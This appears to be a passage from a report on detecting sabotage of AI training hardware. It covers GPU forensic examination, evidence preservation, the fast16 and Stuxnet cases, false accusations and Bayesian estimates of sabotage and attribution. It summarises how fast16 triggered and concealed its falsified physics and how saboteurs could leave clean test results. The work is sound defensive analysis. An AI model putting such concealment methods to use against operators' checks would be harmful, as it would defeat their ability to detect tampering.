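The method therefore separates bad hardware from bad inputs. If a saboteur lowered a GPU's voltage, the errors would come from a circuit finishing too late, and the classifier should correctly label them a hardware fault. The operator would still not know that someone had caused it. A classifier for sabotaged hardware would need examples of it, and if the saboteur uses the same mechanism as a natural fault, there may be no difference to learn.

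### Examining a suspect GPU

An examination should begin with the steps that alter the machine least, because later steps can destroy the chip. Before anyone turns the machine off, the operator needs to copy its firmware versions, voltage and clock settings, error counts and login records, some of which are lost in a restart.

The first physical step is to move the GPU to another machine and rerun the work that failed. If the errors move with the GPU, the cause is in the card. If they stay with the old machine, the cause may be its power supply, cooling, settings or software that falsifies results. The test takes a few hours to a few days of machine time. Putting a known good GPU in the old machine makes the test more convincing because it checks both the card and the machine.

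The investigator next copies the firmware from the card and compares it with the manufacturer's release for that model. The comparison takes minutes once both copies are available, and it can produce strong evidence of tampering, since ordinary wear does not create a different version that works. A mismatch could still be an old release or a damaged copy, so someone has to work out what the differences do. Reading the firmware directly from its memory chip with separate equipment is safer than copying it through the card, because altered firmware could return a clean copy.

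Firmware that matches the official release can still cause faults, as it did in Intel's desktop processors, so a match rules out only unofficial firmware.

Electrical failure analysis looks for the defect itself. A laboratory runs the chip at many combinations of voltage, temperature and clock speed to find which ones make it fail, and can then locate the weak spot by looking for faint heat or light from the circuits. This can show that the chip has a physical defect, and often what kind. The work needs specialised equipment and the manufacturer's test data, and can take weeks. The analysis can't show why a transistor is worn, so a circuit that someone deliberately aged with a stressful program would give the same result as one that aged naturally.

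The operator will usually depend on the manufacturer for this step, but the manufacturer has a stake in the result. A finding of natural defects could lead to warranty claims, and a finding of factory tampering could be worse for its reputation. An independent laboratory would be more credible in a dispute between states, but it would still need the manufacturer's design data.

The last step is imaging, which can prove that the circuits differ from the design. Such a difference would be the strongest physical evidence of tampering, because wear can damage a circuit but doesn't replace one logic gate with another. According to Dorschel and colleagues, the imaging methods that leave a chip intact aren't good enough yet. X-ray imaging at the necessary detail has required a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, and infrared imaging is too coarse. Electron microscopy shows enough detail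 but destroys the sample.

Imaging is also slow. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to photograph just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. A large data-centre GPU covers about 800 square millimetres. At that rate, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph all of it and would produce about 300,000 false alarms. Modern GPUs have even smaller features, so the real job would be harder. Better software and several microscopes would help, but it is more practical to locate the fault by electrical analysis first and then photograph only that area, which might take days.

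The cost also depends on the layer. *Two Countermeasures* cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, which joins the transistors to the wiring, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. Detecting changes to dopants requires even more specialised imaging, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to be expensive and difficult across a whole chip.

Engineers have to compare all these images with a reference, often a "golden" chip that they believe is free of tampering. A second GPU from the same production lot is a poor reference if someone altered the factory's files, because both chips would contain the change. The manufacturer's original design file is better, provided nobody altered it too.

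### Why "no fault found" settles so little

Many of the GPUs examined will pass every test. The most common reason is probably an intermittent fault that did not appear during testing, since the rarest faults can take hundreds of millions of replays to catch.

The laboratory may also fail to recreate the conditions that produced the errors. A chip that miscalculates in a hot, crowded rack can work perfectly on a cool test bench. Or the GPU may never have had a fault, and the errors came from a software bug or something else in the machine.

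Sabotage can also produce a clean test result. A saboteur could have restored the voltage before the engineers removed the card, or a restart could have cleared a temporary change. A trojan might activate only on a trigger that the tests do not contain. A clean result therefore doesn't show that the errors were natural. It isn't evidence of a clever attack either, because GPUs that nobody tampered with often test clean.

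Several clean results together can be more useful than one. If three GPUs in turn miscalculate in the same slot but all pass tests in other machines, it is unlikely that all three are defective. The operator should then investigate the slot, the machine and the people who manage it.

### How repairs destroy evidence, and how to keep it

Normal maintenance removes evidence. A restart clears temporary settings. A firmware upgrade, which is a routine response to odd behaviour, overwrites the version an investigator would want to see. After a memory error that ECC can't repair, the GPU permanently replaces the affected row with a spare at the next reset, so a test that failed before may now pass.

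Customers often send a faulty GPU back to the vendor in exchange for another, and lose control over who handles the returned card. The vendor may repair it, scrap it or take parts from it. In the *GPUThor* experiments, Lin and colleagues triggered enough errors within 18 hours to make the A6000 eligible for return under Nvidia's policy. They worried mainly about owners abusing the warranty, but a victim who followed the normal return procedure after such an attack would send away the main piece of evidence.

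Keeping the faulty GPUs would not be very expensive. At ByteDance's rate of one per 2.7 million GPU-hours, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have about 32 faulty GPUs a year, or 0.3% of the fleet. An operator could store all of them for a year, or at least those whose errors nobody could explain, and agree with the vendor in advance that this won't void the warranty.

Stored cards are of limited use unless the operator can show where they have been. A custody record lists every person and company that held a GPU, with dates, serial numbers and the condition of any seals. It can narrow the search. If the errors began the day after one technician serviced four machines, and only on those four, the investigator has a specific lead. The record can't prove tampering, though, and a missing entry may only mean that a driver forgot to sign.

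Setting aside a few unopened GPUs from every delivery as samples helps the operator date an alteration. If the suspect card has an alteration that the samples lack, someone probably made it after delivery or targeted that card. If the samples have it too, it was made earlier, in design, manufacture or transit. A few samples won't reliably catch selective tampering. If a saboteur altered 1% of a delivery, ten samples would include an altered card only about 10% of the time.

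Firmware attestation provides a continuous record of a GPU's firmware. When the GPU starts, a protected part of the chip calculates a fingerprint of the firmware and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Another computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the official one. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs support this. With regular checks, an operator could show that the firmware was official on Monday and different on Tuesday, and then look at who had access in between.

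Attestation covers only the firmware it measures, not the transistors underneath, so it would miss a hardware trojan or a worn circuit. A malicious update with the manufacturer's genuine signature would also pass. Attestation may not cover settings such as voltage, which the operator would need to log separately. The operator should store all these logs where the cluster's administrators can't edit them, because the administrators' accounts are among the first things to investigate when sabotage is suspected.

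## Sabotage taken for malfunction, and malfunction taken for sabotage

Engineers outside AI have mistaken sabotage for malfunction, and the reverse. The closest known precedent for corrupting a rival's AI training is fast16, malware from 2005 that made simulations of nuclear explosions give wrong results. Researchers did not publicly explain it until 2026. The better-known Stuxnet damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges that already broke often. In Illinois in 2011, officials mistook a malfunction for sabotage when they blamed Russian hackers for a broken water pump.

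### How fast16 falsified a simulation

*fast16*, published in April 2026 by the US security company SentinelOne, gave the first account of the malware. The malware's two main parts were a program that copied itself from one Windows computer to another and a driver, a component that runs deep inside the operating system. The driver monitored programs as Windows read them from disk, and it rewrote some of their instructions in memory. It did not change the copies on disk, so reinstalling a program would not have fixed the problem.

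The driver examined only programs built with Intel's compiler and compared them with 101 patterns. Most of the code it inserted redirected the program, but one block did arithmetic on the program's numbers. When the researchers searched a large collection of software from the period, fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. These were precision tools for engineering and physics, including LS-DYNA, which simulates car crashes and explosions.

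Symantec's *Fast16*, published the following month, confirmed that the malware targeted LS-DYNA and a similar program called AUTODYN. It also described what triggered the tampering in LS-DYNA. The malware first checked whether the user had chosen one of three mathematical models, all for high explosives. It then waited to tamper until a certain quantity in the simulation had reached five times its starting value and the density of the simulated material had passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre (g/cm³).

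Uranium normally has a density of about 19 g/cm³. According to Symantec, it can reach 30 g/cm³ only in an implosion device, a bomb in which explosives squeeze a uranium core until a chain reaction starts. A simulated car crash would never meet these conditions, so anyone who tested the software on an ordinary problem would have got the right answer.

Above 30 g/cm³ the malware reduced the pressure that the program calculated for the uranium, and the reduction grew with the density. In LS-DYNA it was set to reach 1% of the true pressure at 60 g/cm³. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis from April 2026, found that the reduction followed a straight line. At density d, the program would therefore have used roughly this fraction of the true pressure:

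fraction = 1 − 0.99 × (d − 30)/30

The malware had four other settings for different versions of AUTODYN. The last column of the table applies the same straight-line rule at 33 g/cm³, a density Symantec used in a test.

| Program | End of the scale | Pressure at the end of the scale | Pressure at 33 g/cm³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS-DYNA | 60 g/cm³ | 1% of true value | 90% |
| AUTODYN, setting 1 | 60 g/cm³ | 42% | 94% |
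| AUTODYN, setting 2 | 40 g/cm³ | 10% | 73% |
| AUTODYN, setting 3 | 47 g/cm³ | 10% | 84% |
| AUTODYN, setting 4 | 48 g/cm³ | 8% | 85% |

If an input was between 30 and 65, another, much cruder routine cut the output to a tenth of its correct value and kept it there.

### The same wrong answer on every machine

SentinelOne points out that the victims could have exposed the sabotage by checking their calculations on a separate system. The malware made this harder by copying itself through shared folders to other Windows machines on the local network and starting itself there. It did not install on computers with any of 18 security products or spread beyond the local network, which reduced the chance that an outsider would find it.

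An engineer who doubted a result and reran the simulation on a colleague's computer would probably have got the same false result, and might have taken the agreement as confirmation. Comparing replicas in a GPU cluster has the same weakness, because replicas can agree on a false result.

Some signs suggest that the users did look for a fault. The malware's rules fall into nine or ten groups, each written for a different version of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN. If the attackers added the groups in the order they appear, they added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users saw something odd, blamed the new version and went back to the old one, and that the attackers then added rules for it.

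That story is plausible, but Symantec itself calls the evidence anecdotal. The attackers may not have written the groups in that order, and engineers return to old software for many reasons, such as compatibility with earlier work. The number of versions is better evidence, and it suggests that the attackers updated the malware over several years and knew what software their targets were running.

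### Who the target was, and whether it worked

The code does not identify its target. The argument that it was Iran comes mainly from David Albright, a physicist who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that follows nuclear programmes. In Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the journalist Kim Zetter writes that nuclear experts are certain the target was Iran. Albright himself is more careful, saying that the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium point to Iran, but that he can't exclude North Korea or possibly Syria.

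Academic publications show that Iranians were using both simulation programs at the time. Iranian scientists have continued to publish modelling studies relevant to nuclear weapons, including much more recent ones that the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) reviewed. These publications make Iran a good candidate for the target, but they don't show that fast16 was ever on an Iranian computer.

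US intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, two years before the attackers compiled the malware, but Israeli and German agencies believed the work had resumed in 2005. Albright thinks it continued on a small scale, mostly as computer simulation. If so, the simulations were the best target left, because Iran had no other way to test its designs.

The evidence about who created fast16 comes from tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which a group called the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. The tools included a list of driver names, with instructions for NSA hackers who found someone else's malware on a target's computer. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". Zetter infers that the NSA or an ally created fast16. This is reasonable, though the list shows only that the NSA knew about fast16 and did not want its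 staff to interfere.

Albright and Symantec differ on what the engineers would have seen. Albright thinks the false pressures convinced them that the uranium had not been squeezed hard enough, so they wasted time fixing a design that may have worked. Symantec leaves open whether they saw a false failure, a false success or results that made no sense. In Symantec's test, the tampering made the uranium appear more compressed than it should have been. That fits the physics, because material with too little pressure resists less, so the simulated explosion squeezes it further.

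It is also unclear how well the tampering was hidden. Albright says that engineers would probably not have noticed a change of 1–5%. By the straight-line rule, the reduction passes 5% at a density between about 30.6 and 32.6 g/cm³, depending on the version. Above that density, an expert might well have seen that the numbers were inconsistent, but would not necessarily have suspected sabotage. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zero Day that people in 2005 still mostly trusted their computers.

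No victim has described the effects, so nobody can say whether fast16 delayed a weapon, or by how long. The code is strong evidence that someone with great resources built a tool to corrupt a rival's calculations, and the NSA's list suggests that they also used it.

### Twenty-one years to an explanation

For years, anyone in the security industry could have examined fast16. Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files with dozens of antivirus programs. The Chinese security company Antiy dates the upload to 2016, while Zero Day dates it to October 2017. Even in 2026, only one of the antivirus programs flagged the main file, with limited confidence.

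Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at SentinelOne, noticed the name in the 2017 leak and found the file in 2019. He tried for years to work out what it did, and he and a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, eventually used AI to help analyse it. A file path the developers had left in one component connected it to the driver named in the NSA's list.

The leak had drawn attention to the file and the code showed how it worked, but identifying its purpose took knowledge of weapons design. The Reversemode analysis described the arithmetic in detail and identified the important constants, including 19, 48 and 60, but did not establish what they measured. It offered a guess that the malware made a material look stronger than it was, and expressed doubt that anyone would ever work out the physical process. Symantec recognized the numbers as densities of uranium, with help from Albright's institute.

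Early descriptions of the damage were also wrong. Antiy's *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, which relied on the SentinelOne report, described errors beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit that might build up until a bridge or dam failed. Symantec later found much larger changes and a much narrower target.

Antiy accepts that SentinelOne's technical work is good but argues that publishing it served US psychological warfare in the Middle East. It also objects, correctly, to the claim that fast16 came five years before Stuxnet, since the people behind Stuxnet were already preparing it in 2005. Even if Antiy is right about the motive, the accusation is based on recovered code that is public and that several independent teams have examined, so it doesn't depend on trusting SentinelOne.

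### Centrifuges that were already breaking

Stuxnet attacked machinery instead of calculations, but the damage it did could also pass for ordinary malfunction. It targeted the enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of IR-1 centrifuges, tall tubes spinning about 1,000 times a second, enriched uranium for use as fuel or in a bomb. The IR-1 was an old and fragile design. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, report that up to 10% of these centrifuges could fail each year even in normal operation.

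Iran had learned to keep operating despite centrifuge failures. Its control system shut off a failing centrifuge and kept the others running, and control-room screens showed the failed ones as grey dots. Langner (2013) points out in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that these dots are visible in official press photographs, so a few more would not have alarmed anyone.

The first version of Stuxnet took over the controllers that ran this protection system. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and showed them to the operators in a loop. Meanwhile it closed valves so that gas pressure built up inside the centrifuges. It stopped before the gas could turn solid, which would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once and made the cause fairly easy to find. Langner thinks the attackers more likely meant to strain the rotors so they would break early, perhaps weeks after an attack.

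A second version, in 2009, sped the centrifuges up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up, which made them pass through speeds at which they vibrate. The attackers made less effort to hide this version. Langner thinks that staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

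Around the end of 2009, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. At a normal failure rate of 10% a year, about 220 of the 8,692 centrifuges installed that November would have failed in three months. Albright and colleagues thought a batch of badly made parts was a possible alternative explanation, but they could not see why centrifuges with such parts would have run for months before failing.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could see that something had damaged the centrifuges, but according to Zetter (2011), almost a year passed before they learned what it was. We have little direct testimony about what the Iranian engineers believed. Langner describes engineers in this position as chasing "a demon in the machine", but this is his reconstruction. Iranian officials later gave conflicting accounts. In November 2010, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that software had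 caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, while the head of the nuclear agency said that Iran had stopped the virus before it did any harm.

The discovery came from outside the plant in June 2010, when a small Belarusian security company investigated computers in Iran that kept crashing and restarting, and found malicious files. The 2009 version had gained the ability to copy itself between machines and had spread well beyond Natanz.

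Researchers then matched the code to the Natanz plant. The code contained a motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, the IR-1's normal operating frequency, and a maximum of 1,410 hertz, close to the point where the rotor would fly apart. But in late 2010 Albright's team still could not confirm that Natanz used the type of motor controller the code looked for. The attribution to the United States and Israel rests more on people's accounts than on the code. *The New York Times* published an account from officials in June 2012, and in 2019 the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* reported that Dutch intelligence had helped get the malware inside. After the first infection in 2007, it took about three years to find Stuxnet and about five to identify who made it with any confidence.

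### How much time Stuxnet cost Iran

Langner estimated that Iran's nuclear programme was delayed by more than two years, according to Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program*. Other evidence points to a smaller effect. Albright and colleagues found that Natanz produced more enriched uranium between November 2009 and February 2010, when the damage appeared, than in the months before. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the evidence for a serious delay was weak and that Iran's capacity had grown over the period.

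Production was still far below the centrifuges' design capacity. Iran might have done much better without the attack, but the IR-1 had never worked as designed. Langner himself accepts that the problems of 2009 could, in theory, have had a completely different cause. A two-year delay is possible, but nobody knows how Natanz would have run without Stuxnet, and the public data can't establish it.

Stuxnet may also have done harm after its discovery. Zetter writes in Zero Day that it made Iranian engineers suspect sabotage whenever something went wrong. If so, Iran would have lost time investigating normal breakdowns, with no further effort by the attackers.

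### An accusation inside an AI company

The best-known accusation of sabotage in AI training is against an intern at ByteDance. In October 2024, the company confirmed that it had fired the intern for having "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024). Posts on Chinese social media described a trainee who had inserted code and altered parameters on a group of GPU machines.

According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance alleged that the intern tampered with a research project in June and July out of anger over how the company allocated resources. ByteDance said official projects were unaffected, and it sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. No verdict has become public, and ByteDance has not published the evidence that led it to the intern, so the accusation remains unproven.

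ByteDance dismissed the intern in August, within about three months of the first alleged act. The company controlled the machines and accounts and could question the people involved. A government that suspected a foreign rival would have none of these advantages outside its territory.

There is no sign that the intern, who allegedly changed software, had anything to do with the defective GPUs that ByteDance's engineers found. But the company believes at least one problem in a training cluster was deliberate, so not every unexplained problem can be assumed to be accidental.

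### A Russian login and a broken pump

On 8 November 2011 a water pump burned out in Curran-Gardner, a small public water district near Springfield, Illinois. A repairman checked the control system's logs and saw that someone had logged in from a Russian internet address five months earlier. Two days after the failure, the state's intelligence centre circulated a report of a cyberattack, claiming that hackers had stolen passwords from a software supplier and destroyed the pump by switching the system on and off.

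A security consultant made the report public a week later, and newspapers presented the incident as perhaps the first foreign cyberattack to damage an American utility. Stuxnet had been discovered little more than a year earlier, so the idea no longer seemed far-fetched.

The account that had logged in from Russia belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the control system. He had logged in while on a family holiday there in June, after the district asked him to look at some data. His name was in the log next to the Russian address, but nobody called him before the report went out. After investigators spoke to him, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI announced on 22 November that they had found no evidence of an intrusion.

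The log was accurate and the pump had failed. The mistake was to connect the two events, which were five months apart, without asking the one person who could explain the login. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2012 that the department's intelligence office had repeated the false account in its reporting. A reader who saw the claim from both offices could have thought that two independent sources agreed.

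A GPU operator could easily make the same mistake. A large cluster has frequent natural faults and many administrators, some of whom travel. An investigator who searches several months of logs after each error will nearly always find something that looks odd.

### The server chips that nobody has produced

On 4 October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military agents had hidden tiny spy chips on server circuit boards made for Supermicro, an American company that had its boards assembled in China. It said that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that 17 people, nearly all of them anonymous, had confirmed parts of the story.

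Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in unusual detail. Apple suggested that the reporters had confused the story with a 2016 incident in which it found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory and concluded that the infection was accidental. Within days, British and American cybersecurity agencies said they had no reason to doubt the companies. In December, Supermicro announced that an outside firm had tested a sample of its boards, including types sold to Apple and Amazon, and found no malicious hardware.

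*Bloomberg* did not retract the story. In 2021 it published a longer one, with some named sources, about US investigations into Supermicro products. Supermicro denied that story as well.

Unlike the Illinois report, the chip story has never had a simple innocent explanation that everyone accepts. Still, the claim as published is hard to believe. It described physical chips in servers at dozens of companies, and nobody has publicly shown one in the years since, although security researchers had good reason to look. The companies' denials and tests don't rule it out, because the companies had strong commercial reasons to deny it and tests on a sample can't clear every board.

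Supermicro's shares lost about 40% of their value on the day of the first report, long before anyone could test the accusation. Other researchers could not examine the anonymous testimony as they later examined fast16, so readers had to choose whom to trust. More testimony in 2021 changed few minds on either side.

### The cases that nobody finds

Luck played a large part in the discovery of both fast16 and Stuxnet. Researchers noticed fast16 because thieves had published an NSA document containing its name. The first version of Stuxnet had been on VirusTotal since 2007, but nobody understood it. Langner believes it might never have been identified if the attackers had not released the clumsier version that spread, which still contained the old code.

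Known cases of sabotage are therefore a biased sample, because they include only operations that somebody exposed. When sabotage succeeds completely, the victim believes that a machine broke or a design was poor, and historians can't count the case. Two known operations could be the only two attempted, or there could have been fifty.

For the same reason, the lack of any confirmed state attack on GPU computations is weak evidence that none has happened. It also gives no reason to think one has, since the public record would look the same if nobody had ever tried.

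Because of this bias, the known cases probably also make attribution look easier than it would be for an attack that briefly changed a GPU's voltage. Fast16 and Stuxnet were both software, and researchers found copies that had survived on other machines. A brief voltage change might leave no comparable evidence.

Known false accusations are also a selected sample, because outsiders can correct only those that become public. The Illinois claim leaked, so reporters and federal investigators checked it within two weeks. Classified files may contain many other cases in which an intelligence agency privately and wrongly blamed a rival for a breakdown.

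Searching old evidence can reduce the bias a little. SentinelOne published search patterns for fast16 so that others can look for it in old software collections. When a new kind of tampering becomes known, a GPU operator could search its own records in the same way, but only if it has kept the evidence from failures that seemed ordinary at the time.

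## From strange errors to a probability of sabotage

An operator often begins to suspect sabotage when it sees more silent errors in a year than it expected. Before accusing a rival, it has to estimate how often chance alone would produce that many errors, how probable sabotage is once other explanations are considered, and how probable it is that this particular rival was responsible. The fault rates used here come from ByteDance and Meta. The other inputs, including every probability of sabotage, are illustrative because nobody has the data to estimate them.

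### How many extra faults are surprising

At ByteDance's rate of 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs running all year would average

10,000 × 8,760 × 18 / 35,000,000 ≈ 45 incidents

The number will vary from year to year. If incidents are independent and occur at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, which is roughly how far the count typically falls from the average, is the square root of the average. Here that is √45, or about 7.

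An operator who counts 52 incidents in a year, when the average is 45, has learned very little, since chance produces 52 or more in about one year out of six. Chance produces 65 or more in only about three years out of 1,000, so that count would be much more surprising.

| | 10,000 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Average incidents a year | 45 | 450 |
| Standard deviation | 7 | 21 |
| Standard deviation as a share of the average | 15% | 5% |
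| Chance of 20 or more extra incidents | 0.3% | 18% |
| Extra incidents needed for a 0.3% chance | 20 (44% more) | 60 (13% more) |

The fault count varies more by chance in the larger cluster, but by a smaller share of the total. Twenty deliberate faults would be noticeable among 10,000 GPUs but hard to tell from random variation among 100,000. But sabotage that raised the fault rate by a third would be easier to notice in the larger cluster.

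### Why the real uncertainty is wider

These calculations treat the average of 45 as known, although it comes from only 18 incidents. The 95% interval for ByteDance's rate corresponds to 27 to 71 incidents a year on 10,000 GPUs, which includes a count of 65. Adding the uncertainty in the rate to the random variation raises the standard deviation from 7 to about 13 for 10,000 GPUs, and from 21 to about 108, or 24% of the average, for 100,000 GPUs. This removes most of the larger cluster's advantage, and an operator needs its own fault history to get it back.

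Past incident rates are less useful for a new generation of chips, because the circuits are different and the factory may still be correcting early defects. Even with the same chips, the rate can change as engineers remove the bad ones. At ByteDance it fell from the equivalent of 65 incidents a year on 10,000 GPUs in the first half of the deployment to 25 in the second, if both halves had equal GPU-hours. The count of 65 that looked so unlikely is therefore what a cluster of that size would average at ByteDance's earlier rate.

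A faulty GPU can also cause several incidents before anyone removes it. ByteDance's 18 incidents came from 13 GPUs. Depending on how the repeats were distributed, the standard deviation of the yearly count would be between 8 and 11 instead of 7. Repeats were much more common in Meta's later training job, where seven servers caused all 37 interruptions. If a GPU cluster averaged 45 interruptions a year with that much repetition, the standard deviation would be at least 15, and four extra bad servers could cause 20 extra interruptions.

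Counting faulty devices is better than counting incidents because it removes the effect of repeated failures. At ByteDance's rate, 10,000 GPUs would have about 32 faulty devices a year, with a standard deviation near 6. However, a bad production lot could still make many devices fail together.

An operator who looks in enough places can also find a cluster of faults that arose by chance. With 45 incidents a year, the chance of four or more in a particular week is about 1%, but the chance of at least one such week in the year is about 46%. An operator who also searches a hundred groups, defined by rack, supplier, technician and software version, should expect about one of them to show a one-in-a-hundred result by chance.

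### Why a small chance of coincidence does not prove sabotage

Suppose that, if the faults are natural, the probability of a count as high as 65 is only 0.3%. The operator wants a different probability, that the faults are natural given the count, so the 0.3% does not imply a 99.7% probability of sabotage.

Statisticians call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) discuss it in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society on doctors and nurses suspected of killing patients. Like GPU operators, investigators in these cases have to find out whether there was a crime before they can ask who committed it.

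One example is Jane Bolding, an American nurse tried in 1988. She was the main nurse on duty for 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in a comparable period. An epidemiologist testified that the odds of this happening by chance were one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because the figures showed that she was present but did not connect her to a criminal act.

Bayes' rule gives the probability the operator wants. In its simplest form it uses odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false:

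odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under sabotage than under natural faults. Suppose the operator begins with a 1% probability of sabotage, which is odds of 1 to 99, and finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20. Multiplying the odds by the ratio gives 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20/119, or about 17%. A natural cause is still about five times as likely as sabotage.

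Reaching 90% requires odds of 9 to 1. Starting from 1 to 99, the likelihood ratio would have to be 9 × 99 = 891. The result also depends heavily on the starting probability:

| Probability before the evidence | After a ratio of 20 | After a ratio of 100 | After a ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |

The starting probability is the weakest part of the calculation because it should be based on how often sabotage happens in similar clusters, and there are no confirmed cases to count. Medicine, by contrast, has some documented murders. Green and colleagues put the odds that a given practitioner is a serial killer at around one in millions, so low that even evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million might not make murder more probable than coincidence.

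For GPUs, a reasonable person could start with a 0.1% probability of sabotage in ordinary times and 10% during a crisis with a rival known to carry out sabotage. But if the rival's motive is the reason for starting at 10%, the investigator can't count that motive again as evidence.

### How much a high count can add

To get a likelihood ratio from a count, the operator has to say what sabotage would look like as well as what chance would look like. Suppose the natural average is 45 and a saboteur would add 20 more on average. The ratio for a count of 65 is then

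e⁻²⁰ × (65/45)⁶⁵ ≈ 50

This is the highest ratio a count of 65 can give against an average of 45, because it assumes the saboteur added exactly the number that fits best. If the saboteur was equally likely to have added any number between 0 and 100, the ratio falls to about 10.

Besides chance, innocent causes such as a bad production lot or a faulty update could also produce 20 extra incidents. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) describes how to include several explanations. The investigator estimates how probable the evidence is under each innocent explanation and averages the results, giving more weight to the more plausible explanations. The investigator then does the same for the guilty explanations and divides one average by the other.

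Suppose that in 5% of years without sabotage, a bad lot or faulty update adds an average of 20 incidents, as many as the saboteur would. The ratio for a count of 65 then falls from 50 to about 14. Even for higher counts, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.05 = 20 if such an accident makes the count as likely as sabotage does. If the probability of sabotage starts at 1%, the count alone can therefore raise it to at most 17%.

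Green and colleagues describe a rise in deaths on a neonatal ward in England that led to suspicion of misconduct. A statistician worked out the date the death rate rose, and a doctor recognised it as the day the ward changed its milk formula supplier. A GPU operator could do the same by comparing the date the extra faults began with the dates of deliveries, updates and cooling changes.

A high count is therefore a good reason to investigate, but proving sabotage takes other kinds of evidence. Colleagues of the English doctor Harold Shipman noticed that unusually many of his patients were dying, but a first police investigation in 1998 did not find enough evidence to charge him. The case against him became strong when police found altered wills and falsified medical records. For a GPU operator, altered firmware or a false entry in a maintenance log could be as important.

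### From sabotage to a particular rival

Even strong evidence of sabotage leaves the question of who did it. The probability that a certain rival was responsible is

P(rival did it) = P(sabotage) × P(rival did it, if it was sabotage)

Suppose that, before looking at evidence about the culprit, an investigator thinks that if there was sabotage, there is a 50% chance the rival state did it and a 50% chance that another state, an insider acting alone or someone else did. The investigator then finds that someone logged in through a server the rival has used before, which is three times as probable if the rival did it as if anyone else did. Still assuming sabotage, the probability that the rival did it rises to (3 × 50)/(3 × 50 + 50) = 75%.

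If the probability of sabotage is 17%, the probability that this rival sabotaged the cluster is 13%. If the probability of sabotage is 90%, the probability that the rival did it is 68%. To be 90% sure that the rival did it, the investigator would need to be about 95% sure that the cluster was sabotaged and about 95% sure that, if it was, the rival was responsible.

*ARCANE* (2026), a method for recognising hackers from traces they left in earlier attacks, applies Bayes' rule to a list of possible attackers. It first gives every attacker the same probability, then updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. Older traces count for less because attackers change their tools.

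The probabilities on such a list of suspects have to add up to 100%. This makes sense after a known intrusion, but with a strange GPU error it would assume sabotage, which is the point in dispute. An investigator could add "nobody did it" to the list, but equal starting probabilities would then be absurd, because with ten suspects an innocent explanation would start at only 9%.

The list also has to include people with no connection to a rival state. ByteDance, for example, accused its own intern of sabotage. There are no known earlier attacks on GPU computations to compare with, so any method that relies on an attacker's past habits would have to draw on evidence from other kinds of hacking.

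### What the clues are worth

Some clues help to show whether the faults were deliberate, while others help to identify the culprit only if there was one.

| Clue | Innocent explanation | Does it suggest intent? | Does it point to an author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty GPUs share a production lot or supplier | A manufacturing defect | Weakly | It narrows down who had access |
| Many machines make the same error | A design flaw, shared software, or one error spreading through the network | Somewhat | Rarely |
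| Errors appear in only one workload | A defect that certain operations or numbers expose | Weakly, unless the errors follow the project instead of the calculation | It may suggest who knew about the project |
| Errors begin at a significant time | A new workload, an update, heat, or many GPUs reaching the same age | Weakly | Weakly, and it is easy to fake |
| Errors worsen with age | Normal wear | No, it slightly favours a natural cause | No |
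| The firmware differs from the official version | An old release, a damaged copy, or an unrecorded change by staff | Strongly, if the difference causes the errors and looks designed to | Sometimes, through the code, the signing key or access records |

Errors that appear in only one workload are weaker evidence of sabotage than they seem, because many natural faults follow the same pattern. An investigator can run the same calculation on the same inputs under another project's name. If the errors continue, an ordinary defect could be responsible. If they repeatedly disappear when only the name changes, a worn circuit is unlikely to be the cause, though a difference in software settings still might be.

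The timing of errors can also mislead. Zheng and colleagues found that 40% of ByteDance's cases appeared around a year after deployment. If a company installs thousands of GPUs in the same month, many of their faults could appear together a year later, perhaps just as the company starts an important training run.

Engineers who suspect sabotage may start to see clues in events they would previously have ignored. When a child died unexpectedly in the care of the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk, hospital officials looked back and classified eight earlier deaths or resuscitations during her shifts as suspicious. Green and colleagues recommend withholding potentially biasing facts from some investigators. At a GPU company, one engineer could classify the faults without knowing which machines a suspected technician had handled, and another could then compare the results with the access records.

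### Why related clues must not be multiplied

An investigator can multiply the likelihood ratios of independent clues, so two clues with ratios of 10 and 5 have a combined ratio of 50. But clues about GPU faults often have the same cause.

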